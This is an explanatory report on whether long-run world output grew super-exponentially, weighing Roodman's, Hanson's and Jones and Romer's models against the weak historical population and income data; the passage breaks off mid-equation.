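# Did World Output Grow Super-Exponentially? The Long-Run Evidence from Jones and Romer, Hanson and Roodman

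## What does super-exponential growth mean?

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Money earning a fixed 3% annual interest grows exponentially, doubling about every 23 years. If the bank raised the interest rate whenever the balance went up, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the account would grow super-exponentially.

For most of history, world output hardly changed within a lifetime, and now it doubles in a couple of decades. Researchers who study very long-run growth disagree about how it sped up. Some see one long acceleration, going back at least to the first farmers some ten thousand years ago, in which growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Others see long stretches of roughly steady growth separated by a few jumps to faster growth, above all with the arrival of farming and then of industry around 1800. The two views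 support rather different guesses about growth in the coming century.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts GWP at $74 trillion for 2019, twice the figure for 2000. These are 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. In 2021 dollars, the 2019 total is much larger, about $152 trillion, but the growth since 2000, which is what matters here, is nearly the same.

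The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at its current growth rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and about 700 years at 0.1%. The International Monetary Fund forecasts that world output will grow 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

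These rates refer to total output, which grows when there are more people, when each person produces more, or both. The world economy has grown by roughly 3.4% a year since 2000, with about 2.2 points coming from gains per person and the rest from population growth. Before 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, and nearly all growth in output came from population growth. In such a Malthusian economy, extra output leads to more people rather than lasting gains in income per person. A better plough, for example, lets families feed more children, and the population grows until the average person is about as poor as before.

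So total output can accelerate for thousands of years while living standards stay flat. Living standards can also rise for a long time without their growth accelerating. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his plainer account, that income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Those two centuries of constant growth are compatible with the sharp upward turn in world output since the Stone Age, because the two series measure different things over different periods.

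### Why a constant rate fails

Suppose world output had always grown at 3% a year. Going back from Roodman's figure of $73.6 trillion for 2019, it would halve about every 23 years and reach $1 for the whole planet around the year 940. That is impossibly low, so growth of 3% a year must be recent.

A much lower constant rate doesn't fit the data either. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, which is four million people at $400 each. By 2019 output had risen about 46,000-fold, or 15.5 doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 780 years, with growth of 0.09% a year, but the most recent one took 19 years. Constant growth at that rate would also put output in 1820 at about $62 trillion, while Roodman's figure is $741 billion.

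This conclusion depends little on the figure for 10,000 BCE. If that figure were ten times too high or too low, the average doubling time would still be between about 640 and 990 years. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a longer series, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, and reports growth rates that range over five orders of magnitude. Growth has certainly accelerated, then, but people dispute the shape of the acceleration and when it began.

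### The growth equation

Most of the debate turns on one short equation:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output and s is a constant that sets the general pace of growth. B, the scale exponent, determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy.

- At B = 0, Y^B equals 1 whatever the size of the economy, so the growth rate is always s. This is exponential growth.
- With B between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with output but less than in proportion. At B = 0.5 an economy has to become four times as large to grow twice as fast.
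- At B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Some authors write the same relation for the yearly increase in output instead of the percentage, and the exponent is then 1 + B. AI Impacts finds that a doubling of the world economy multiplied the yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4. Exponential growth would have multiplied it by exactly 2. The AI Impacts range puts B between 0.5 and 0.75, which includes Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55.

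Each doubling of output takes 2^(-B) times as long as the one before. At B = 1, each takes half as long. Scott Alexander's *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), a blog post on why the acceleration stopped, gives the example of a population of 100 million in the year 1 that takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, then 125. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. At B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 1,000 years is followed by doublings of about 680, 470 and 320 years. Infinitely many doublings still fit into a finite time, roughly 3,150 years.

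That is why the word "hyperbolic" causes confusion. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), a sceptical review of the evidence, uses it for the hypothesis that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Roodman objected, in a comment on the review, that what mattered was whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to infinity if projected forward. He is right about the mathematics, and this report uses "hyperbolic" for every B above 0. But evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against acceleration as such, so readers have to check each time which of the two claims an author is rejecting.

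### The explosion date

With B above 0 the equation gives an infinite output at a finite date, the explosion date. The time left until then follows in a few steps. Consider the quantity Y^(-B), which is 1 divided by Y^B and shrinks towards zero as output grows. Its yearly change is

−B × Y^(-B) × growth rate = −B × Y^(-B) × s × Y^B = −sB

The two powers of Y cancel, so Y^(-B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero after its starting value divided by its yearly fall:

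years left = Y^(-B) / (sB) = 1 / (B × s × Y^B) = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 3% growth, the explosion is 33 years away if B = 1 (1/0.03) and 61 years away if B = 0.55 (1/(0.55 × 0.03)). AI Impacts puts it about 200 years away for an economy growing at 1%, which matches the formula with B = 0.5.

| Scale exponent B | Growth rate when output doubles | Next four doublings, starting from 3% growth | Years to explosion |
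|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 23, 23, 23, 23 years | never |
| 0.55 | × 1.46 | 19, 13, 9, 6 years | 61 |
| 1 | × 2 | 17, 8, 4, 2 years | 33 |

The formula is easy to misuse because it needs only B and today's growth rate. If growth stays at 3%, the formula gives 61 years today and 61 years again a decade from now. An explosion date that keeps receding like this is a sign that the equation no longer describes the economy.

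Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in his field does. His study of feedback loops in AI research, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the same mathematics. He says researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before the explosion date, much as exponential growth in an animal population stops when food runs short. Roodman points out that the equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread at once, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. Any delay prevents an infinity, though output could still become very large. The explosion date is better read as a measure of how steeply a fitted curve accelerates than as a forecast for a particular year.

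Growth can also accelerate forever without an explosion date. Ord's main example is doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output, so each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Doubling times shrink roughly as 1,000, 500, 333, 250 and so on, but their sum has no limit, so output never becomes infinite. The first two steps are the same as in Alexander's series of 1,000, 500, 250 and 125, and the third differs by about 80 years. World output has doubled only some 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and the early doublings are poorly dated, so a good fit to one of these curves is weak evidence against the other. It is therefore much safer to say that growth has accelerated than that it has been heading for infinity.

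### Three hypotheses

The evidence has to separate three accounts of the past.

1. **A constant rate.** B is 0 and s never changes, apart from random ups and downs.
2. **Smooth acceleration.** B is above 0 and the same relation between size and growth holds throughout. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push output off the curve for a while, but farming and industry are parts of the trend and not breaks in it.
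3. **A few jumps.** Growth is roughly exponential within each era, and the rate leaps when a new way of producing things takes over. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, gave this step-change account its first formal model, with hunting, farming and industry as the main eras.

The arithmetic above rules out a constant growth rate for history as a whole, but the list includes it because much of the statistical work compares other models against it. Garfinkel notes that Roodman mostly compares acceleration with constant growth, while his own review mostly compares it with a one-off step around the Industrial Revolution. A model of accelerating growth can easily fit the data better than constant growth does, but that is little evidence that it also fits better than a one-off step.

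### What a straight line can hide

The most striking exhibit for smooth acceleration is a graph on which ten thousand years of output fall close to a straight line. Output runs up the vertical axis on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The horizontal axis is logarithmic too, but it measures the years left until some chosen date in the future. The growth equation explains the choice of axes. Its solution is

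log Y = constant − (1/B) × log(years left until the explosion date)

which is a straight line with a slope of −1/B. When Roodman draws GWP this way, counting the years till 2050, the agricultural and industrial revolutions become mild waves around the line.

But whoever draws the graph has to pick the date first. Hanson, who also used 2050, calls it "somewhat arbitrary". Alexander says much the same of 2020, which he counts back from in a similar graph of doubling times. In his plain-language account, Roodman used 2047, the date his own fitted model gave. The physicists Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

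The choice of date affects the modern end of the graph much more than the ancient end. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the chosen date is 2047, the time left falls from 47 years to 28 over that period, and the slope implies a B of 0.75. The same doubling implies a B of 0.30 if the date is 2100 and 1.45 if it is 2030. But moving the date from 2047 to 2100 changes the horizontal distance between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 by only about 1%. Anyone free to choose the date can therefore change the slope of the modern end until it lines up with the rest.

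The scale also hides detail. With 2050 as the date, the nine thousand years up to 1050 CE take up as much width as the nine centuries from 1050 to 1950, or the nine decades from 1950 to 2040. A jump in the growth rate that lasted a few generations is therefore hard to see. The plot is still good evidence against the first hypothesis, because a constant growth rate over the whole period would produce a visible curve instead of a straight line, whichever of these dates is used. It is poor evidence for choosing between the other two hypotheses.

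Other graphs avoid the problem. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots 1 divided by world population against calendar time. If B is 1, that quantity falls in a straight line, and the explosion date is where the line reaches zero, in this case 2030. This method doesn't require choosing a date in advance, but it does require a value of B. Hanson's second graph needs neither, because it plots the growth rate against the level of output rather than time. AI Impacts does the same with doubling times. On logarithmic scales, a constant growth rate then appears as a flat line, smooth acceleration as a slope equal to B, and a few jumps as a staircase. Hanson concedes that the result looks noisier, since growth rates fluctuate more than levels do. Distinguishing a slope from a staircase also requires growth rates from within the farming era, which have to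 be calculated from estimates of output because nobody measured it at the time.

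## Where do the figures for ancient output come from?

A figure for world output in the distant past is the number of people alive multiplied by the average income per person. For 5000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 5 million people by $404 a year and gets $2.02 billion. For 1 CE, he multiplies 168 million by $467 and gets $78.4 billion. These incomes are in 1990 dollars.

Nearly all the growth in estimated ancient output comes from population growth. In Roodman's series, population rises 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rises by 17%. A graph of ancient output therefore has nearly the same shape as a graph of ancient population, and most of its errors come from the population estimates.

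### Population before censuses

Modern censuses began in the late 18th century, and most countries held their first one in the 19th. Historians can go further back only in the few places that have the necessary records. Guinnane (2021) describes one case in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. The historians Wrigley and Schofield worked backwards from the 1841 English census, using estimates of births, deaths and migration, to estimate the population for every year back to 1541.

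Newberry's (2023) survey of the available series, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, considers two kinds of physical evidence. Mutations in today's gene pool hold traces of past population growth and decline, and larger populations leave behind more bones, tools and pots. Neither method yet gives a usable world total, although radiocarbon dates provide some evidence about particular regions. All the main series therefore rest on what Newberry calls educated guesswork.

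The usual source for the time before farming is an article Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. He put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He got the middle figure by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Hanson dismissed these numbers as old speculations and preferred two newer ones, but Roodman found problems with both. One, 20,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence and counts only the breeding population from which living people descend. The other, half a million people at some point between one million and 500,000 BCE, seems to contain a slip, because multiplying the area and density given for it yields 9.65 million. Its author, Kenneth Weiss, readily assumed that his paper was wrong when Roodman wrote to him. So Roodman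 kept Deevey's figures for the longest version of his series, though his preferred estimates start in 10,000 BCE and don't depend on them.

The key source for figures from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The book has a population graph for each country or region, and McEvedy and Jones were candid about how little evidence they had for many of them. They wrote that they hadn't just pulled the figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." They knew of nothing they could use to calculate the Maghreb's population before the 19th century. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their graph starts in 400 BCE.

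Guinnane worked out how they filled such gaps. Often they projected backwards from the first census at suspiciously round rates. Austria, for example, gains exactly 250,000 people every 50 years from 1650 to 1800. They also based some countries' figures on those of their neighbours. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Elsewhere they estimated how many people a place could have fed, given the kind of economy they believed it had. Newberry adds that they based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today.

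Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, and some of his objections matter less for a world total. For example, McEvedy and Jones rounded their figures so much that Portugal's growth in the 15th century could be anything from 19% to 58%, but rounding to the nearest 5 million hardly affects a world population of 170 million. The borrowing is a more serious problem, because when dozens of countries share one assumed growth rate, an error in that rate shifts all their figures in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many of them would cancel out in the total. About 35% of the countries in the atlas have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

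The output figures may also be circular. If a population estimate was based on assumptions about the economy, multiplying it by income per person mostly reproduces those assumptions.

The world population figure for 1 CE is the biggest problem for anyone asking whether growth accelerated. McEvedy and Jones disagreed with an earlier author about the population in 1000, and they defended their own numbers partly on the ground that a total for 1 CE some 100 million lower "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected. The demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr call this a dangerous circularity, and they seem right, because a number chosen to fit a curve is poor evidence of the curve's shape. A higher figure for 1 CE would mean faster growth before that date and slower growth after it, so this one number strongly affects whether growth appears to have accelerated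 during the farming era.

### Why the estimates agree

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) plotted eight population series on one graph and found them close together, except for one estimate for 5000 BCE that was about eight times as high as the others. De Long warned that this agreement did not make the figures correct. Roodman likewise finds that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%.

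Researchers mostly copied each other's estimates, so the agreement between them offers little reassurance. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier, and they acknowledged that their totals resembled their predecessors' largely because they had built them that way. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 study of population and technology is the classic statement of the acceleration view, used McEvedy and Jones's atlas for figures from 10,000 BCE onward and Deevey for earlier ones. De Long then used Kremer's series. Angus Maddison, the economist behind the best-known estimates of historical income, also relied on the atlas for most places before 1500. He revised it where he had better research, changing 23% of the country figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500.

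The figures are less well sourced for earlier periods. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to their origin. As far as he could tell, they all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those figures cover more than nine thousand of the twelve thousand years in the usual graph.

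The main alternative to McEvedy and Jones's population estimates comes from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. He criticised other authors for avoiding the difficulties of ancient periods by assuming more or less regular exponential growth, but his own method was not much firmer. He said he lacked the means and time to go back through the documents, so he collected the published figures for each country, drew a curve through them guided by what he knew of its history, and extended the curve into the past. His series starts in 400 BCE, so it can't be used to check estimates for earlier dates.

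The most detailed series is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which a Dutch group built for climate researchers who need maps of past land use. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) describe version 3.2 in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*. They took most of their population figures for the years before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, from Maddison and from the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, who took his early figures from Biraben. They added figures for provinces and states where they could find them. According to Baselight's *History Database Of The Global Environment*, version 3.3 has since replaced it and runs to 2023.

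Roodman decided against using HYDE's totals because the database fills the gaps between older estimates with evenly spaced values, and a statistical model would treat each of those as a new observation, though it adds no information. That decision seems right. Newberry describes HYDE as essentially identical to the atlas, which is misleading for some of its totals, although HYDE does descend from the atlas. It has 19 million people in 5000 BCE, nearly four times Roodman's 5 million, and 232 million in 1 CE, where he has 168 million, even though the two series have largely the same sources. With 19 million people and the same output of $404 per person, world output in 5000 BCE would be $7.7 billion instead of $2.02 billion.

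### Income per person

Nobody kept the accounts needed to calculate average world income in 1 CE. Maddison estimated it at $467, with $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500. He took $400 as subsistence, roughly the least that people can live on. His estimates are in effect a judgement that the average person stayed poor and hardly got richer for fifteen centuries.

There is decent evidence that people in the past were poor. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a longer version of the 1998 paper, De Long admits to making data up "out of thin air", but he gives reasons for his figures. European settlers in America, who had plenty of land and food, roughly doubled in number every generation, but world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have had barely enough to keep their numbers steady. Skeletons also suggest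 poverty, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 inches today. Evidence like this can show that people were very poor, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish an average income of $450 from one of $550. Heights also show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the industrial age, so they give no sign of a slow rise in income.

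De Long's own estimates rest on the Malthusian argument that extra income leads to extra people, so population growth should indicate how far income stood above subsistence. From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied this relation to Kremer's population series back to one million BCE. It gives an income of about $340 per person where population hardly grows. Around 1 CE, population grew by roughly 0.055% a year, which adds $64 and makes $404.

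He then made a second adjustment, for the wider choice of goods now available. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary income statistics do not count this benefit. So he multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. In this version, which he preferred, income per person in 1 CE falls from $404 to $109 and world output from $69 billion to $18.5 billion. He also published the figures without this adjustment.

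Roodman rejects both steps. The link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions, and he doubts that it holds for the millennia when those conditions prevailed. He also questions parts of the calculation. Several of the data points behind the $1,165 are themselves interpolations, and De Long smoothed population growth by averaging three neighbouring periods without regard to their length, so for 1 CE the thirteen years from 1 to 14 count as much as the two centuries on either side. Roodman preferred to leave out all adjustments like the fourfold one, because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and he could not measure that improvement. Newberry is also unconvinced by the adjustment, arguing that people in 1800 did not miss what they had never known.

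Roodman's remaining objection, that De Long's income estimates follow a different pattern from Maddison's later figures, is weaker. De Long's method has income rising from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000, and then only to $512 in 1500, while Maddison has a small fall followed by a clear rise. But Maddison's early benchmarks are also largely assumptions, so the mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Newberry prefers De Long's unadjusted series to the version that holds income constant before 1500, because the constant version assumes there was no income growth to find. The choice makes little difference to output in 1 CE, which is $69 billion in one series and $78 billion in the other.

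### Roodman's interpolation and the Black Death

For income per person, Roodman uses $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and Maddison's benchmarks from 1 CE onward. His figure for 1500 is $625 rather than $566 because he included later revisions for Western Europe. Between benchmarks, he assumes that income moves in step with population, so when population has covered half the distance to the next benchmark on a logarithmic scale, income has too.

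This method interpolates between income estimates without explaining why income changed, so the relationship it implies between population and income differs from period to period. Before 1 CE, a 10% rise in population comes with a 0.4% rise in income. Between 1 and 1000, it comes with a 0.6% fall, because income declines while population grows in Maddison's estimates. Between 1000 and 1500, it comes with a rise of more than 6%.

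The last of these relations gives an odd result for the 14th century. World population falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, mainly because of the Black Death, so the interpolation lowers income per person from $551 to $541. Historians generally think that average incomes in Europe rose after the plague, as a Malthusian would expect, because the survivors had more land each. Roodman points out the problem, and his table includes a separate series for France, taken from research on wages and prices, in which income per person rises by 26% over the same century.

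Europe was only part of the world, so the true change in world average income is uncertain, but its direction affects whether output fell. Roodman's figures show output falling by 4% over the century, from $198 billion to $190 billion. If average income had risen by 3%, output would not have fallen. De Long's series does show income rising, from $406 in 1340 to $476 in 1400, though partly by luck, because his smoothing brings the recovery of population after 1400 into the figure for 1400.

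### What the Maddison Project has changed

Maddison died in 2010, and a group of scholars known as the Maddison Project has continued his work. Its 2020 release focused on the period before 1820 and gives higher incomes and slower growth for preindustrial Europe than Maddison's estimates did. The latest release, from 2023, extends the country series to 2022.

Neither release includes a world total for the years before 1820. Adding up the regions doesn't give a reliable one, because the set of places with estimates changes over time. When Newberry did this with the 2020 release, income per person rose sharply around 1250 and then drifted down until about 1700, which seems to reflect the changing coverage rather than real changes in income. Our World in Data's world output series, updated in July 2026, still combines the 2023 release with Maddison's 2010 database, so the old benchmarks remain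 in use for world output before 1820.

### How large the errors could be

HYDE is unusual in putting margins on its population figures. The table sets them beside the populations that Roodman uses.

| Year | HYDE 3.2 population | Margin | Range | Population in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 million | ±100% | under 0.01 to 8.9 million | 4 million |
| 5000 BCE | 19 million | about ±90% | 2 to 36 million | 5 million |
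| 1 CE | 232 million | ±75% | 58 to 406 million | 168 million |
| 1700 | 592 million | ±25% | 444 to 740 million | 603 million |
| 1900 | 1,643 million | ±5% | 1,561 to 1,725 million | 1,563 million |

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give a margin of 95% for 10,000 BCE in their discussion of uncertainty, but the range they print corresponds to the 100% that Roodman cites. They based their margins partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they attach no probability to them. Their range for 1 CE is much wider than that of the published estimates, which run from 170 to 330 million people. The extra width is sensible because those estimates have so much in common.

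HYDE's margins of error are lopsided when expressed as ratios, which matters for measuring growth. Its central figure for population in 1 CE is four times the bottom of the range, but the top is only 1.75 times the central figure. The ±100% margin for 10,000 BCE puts the lower limit at zero people, which is certainly wrong. The margins cover only population, so any error in income adds to the uncertainty. Roodman uses them to give less weight to uncertain observations, and the oldest count about a third as much as modern ones.

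Growth rates are more uncertain than levels because they depend on two uncertain figures. HYDE's central estimates imply that population grew by about 0.055% a year between 1 CE and 1700. Combining the highest figure for 1 CE with the lowest for 1700 gives 0.005%, a doubling time of about 13,000 years. The opposite combination gives 0.15%, a doubling time of about 460 years. Both extremes are unlikely.

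## What do Jones and Romer show, and how do they explain it?

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts", broad regularities that a theory of economic growth ought to explain. The first five are that output per worker and capital per worker grow at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the division of income between workers and owners of capital hardly change. The sixth is that fast-growing countries differ in their growth rates, over a range of roughly 2 to 5%.

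Much of Kaldor's list has held up. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, finds that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. The share of income going to workers has been less stable recently. In the United States it averaged about 66% between 1948 and 2000, but had fallen to 61% by 2012. Someone who knew only Kaldor's facts would probably guess that economies grow exponentially.

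Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, drew up a new list of six facts that covers a much longer period. The first three are that markets have widened, that growth has accelerated for thousands of years, and that growth rates vary more among countries further behind the technological frontier. The other three are that measured inputs explain less than half of the income gaps between countries, that workers everywhere are becoming better educated, and that the relative wages of educated workers have shown no lasting fall even though there are many more of them. Kaldor's facts were mainly about physical capital, such as machines and buildings, while Jones and Romer focus on ideas, institutions, population and skills.

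Accelerating growth, their Fact 2, doesn't contradict Kaldor, who was summarising the growth of the twentieth century.

### The evidence for acceleration

Jones and Romer's main evidence is a graph, drawn from Maddison's data, of population and income per person since 1 CE in "the West", meaning the United States and 12 western European countries. Both lines get steeper, which on the graph's logarithmic scale means that growth rates rose. The growth rates below are based on numbers Jones later published for selected years. The last column combines his figures for income and population.

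| Period | Income per person, % a year | Population, % a year | Total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 2.70 |

These figures cover only the West, although Jones says Maddison's world figures show a similar pattern. The countries included are also ones that ended up rich, and Jones and Romer point out that China was the most advanced country in 1300. Some of the West's growth after 1000 may therefore have come from catching up. The figures before 1500 also have all the weaknesses of Maddison's early benchmarks.

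The table is hard to fit with one smooth curve. A single growth equation needs the same scale exponent B throughout, but comparing the growth rate in each period with the size of the economy around the middle of that period gives a B of about 0.3 for the change from 1000–1500 to 1500–1820, 1.0 for the change to 1820–1900, and 0.1 for the change to 1900–2006. Most of the acceleration since 1000 came in one step, in the nineteenth century. Either a smooth trend with large random shocks or a one-off jump could produce this pattern.

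Jones and Romer go back much further for population, reporting that it grew by 0.016% a year between 25,000 BCE and 1 CE, from 3.3 million to 170 million, doubling about every 4,400 years. In recent decades it has grown about 100 times as fast. Both early figures are weak. The 3.3 million is Deevey's, and the 170 million is close to the total that McEvedy and Jones defended partly because it suited a rising curve. But over 25,000 years, even a large error makes little difference to the average growth rate. If the figure for 25,000 BCE were ten times too high or too low, the rate would still be between 0.007% and 0.025%.

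An average over so long a period doesn't show how growth varied within it. The series comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In its table, population grows by about 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, by 0.14% between 1000 and 500 BCE, and not at all between 200 and 400 CE.

The remaining evidence measures technology more directly. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, followed the price of artificial light, a service that people have wanted since the Stone Age, because most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800. Jones and Romer use his figures to calculate how fast the price fell, after inflation:

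- Between 38,000 and 1750 BCE it fell by only about 17% in total, as sesame oil replaced animal and vegetable fat.
- By the early 1800s candles and whale oil had cut it by another 87%, or 0.06% a year.
- In the nineteenth century, which brought the carbon filament lamp, it fell by 2.3% a year.
- In the twentieth century, with tungsten filaments and fluorescent lighting, it fell by 6.3% a year.

At 2.3% a year a price falls by about 90% in a century, and at 6.3% by more than 99%.

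This series doesn't depend on guesses about ancient population, but it covers only one service, and one that improved enormously, so it can't stand in for the whole economy. Nordhaus also found that ordinary price indexes have overstated the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. If they similarly overstate the prices of other goods, official statistics understate modern growth, and the contrast with the distant past is even greater.

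The evidence for Fact 2 convincingly shows that growth is far faster now than it was for most of history. It does not establish that the rate rose smoothly, and Jones and Romer don't fit a curve to it. Their case for a continuous process rests on their explanation of the acceleration.

### Why ideas make size matter

The explanation starts from a difference between ideas and other inputs to production. Jones and Romer give the example of a carpenter building a house. The land, the measuring tape and the carpenter's time are rival goods, meaning that nobody else can use them for another house at the same moment. But the carpenter also knows that a triangle with sides of three, four and five units has a right angle. This idea is nonrival, because every carpenter in the world can use it at the same time.

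Their other example is oral rehydration therapy. A drink of water with salt, minerals and a little sugar can save a child who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. The ingredients are rival, since each child needs a separate drink, but somebody had to discover the recipe only once. The recipe now saves millions of lives a year.

Ideas are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once, so a bigger economy gets more out of them. If a country doubles its land, tools and workers but keeps the same ideas, it can build a second copy of everything it had, so output doubles. If it doubles its stock of ideas as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. More people means less land for each person, which lowers living standards, but they also discover more ideas that everyone can use, which raises them.

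It is hard to estimate how much the discovery of ideas depends on the number of people looking for them. Jones and Romer consider what would happen if China's development doubled the number of researchers in the world. Depending on the strength of the effect, income per person in countries that share China's ideas would eventually be 1.2 to 4 times as high as it would otherwise have been. The same uncertainty affects their account of the past.

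### The model step by step

Jones and Romer adapt a model by Kremer and the demographer Ronald Lee. It has three parts.

**Output.** People produce output Y with ideas A, land X and labour L:

Y = A × X^β × L^(1−β)

The exponent β, called land's share, measures how much output depends on land. In a competitive economy, it is also the fraction of income that goes to landowners. The amount of land never changes, so we can set X to 1 and drop it from the equation.

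Each person comes up with α new ideas a year in the course of other work, so a population of L adds αL ideas a year.

The economy is Malthusian, and population adjusts at once, so income per person, Y/L, stays at subsistence. If we measure output so that subsistence equals 1, then Y/L = 1.

Combining output and subsistence gives A × L^(−β) = 1, or

A = L^β

This is the stock of ideas that a population of L needs in order to feed itself on a fixed amount of land. It also means that ideas grow β times as fast as population, in percentage terms. The growth rate of ideas is the number of new ideas divided by the number of existing ones:

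growth rate of A = αL / A = αL / L^β = α × L^(1−β)

Dividing by β gives the growth rate of population:

growth rate of L = (α/β) × L^(1−β)

Income per person is constant, so total output grows at the same rate as population. This is the growth equation with B = 1 − β. Land's share is less than 1, so B is above 0 and growth accelerates.

If β is one-third, for example, feeding twice as many people requires 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as many ideas. The next doubling requires another 26% increase, which means 1.26 times as many new ideas as the first. But twice as many people are now looking for them, so the second doubling takes 1.26/2, or 0.63, times as long as the first.

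The subsistence assumption has some support. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries in the centuries up to 1500. As a Malthusian would expect, better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but had no significant effect on income per person. I put more weight on the population result, because estimates of income before 1500 are so rough that the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

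Like any equation with B above 0, the model gives an infinite population at a finite date, but this result depends on its exact mathematical form. Roodman notes that Lee's original version has the same feedback between people and technology but a different form, and it produces doubly exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. The theory is therefore a reason to expect growth to accelerate, but not to expect one of these kinds of acceleration over the other.

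### Do old ideas help people find new ones?

The model assumes that finding a new idea is equally hard however many people already have. That could be wrong in either direction. Old ideas may help, as the invention of writing surely did, or people may find the easy ideas first and leave only hard ones. Jones proposed a more general equation in the early 1990s that allows for both:

new ideas per year = α × L × A^φ

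If φ is above 0, existing ideas make new ones easier to find. If φ is below 0, they make new ones harder to find. Dividing by A and substituting A = L^β as before gives

growth rate of L = (α/β) × L^(1 − β(1−φ))

so the scale exponent is now

B = 1 − β(1−φ)

With φ = 1, the land term disappears and B is 1 for any β. This is Kremer's simple model, in which the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. With φ = 0 and a land share of one-third, B is two-thirds.

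Modern research data suggest a much lower φ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Their estimate of φ is −2.1, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). With a land share of one-third, that makes B about −0.03. Growth in the model would then be almost exactly exponential, with no acceleration.

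This explains an objection that Garfinkel raises in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He points out that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one uses newer data for a key parameter, and that the choice of estimation method matters. Jones and Romer's own figures show how much it matters. If technology grows at a constant rate in this model, then

φ = 1 − (growth rate of the number of people seeking ideas) / (growth rate of technology)

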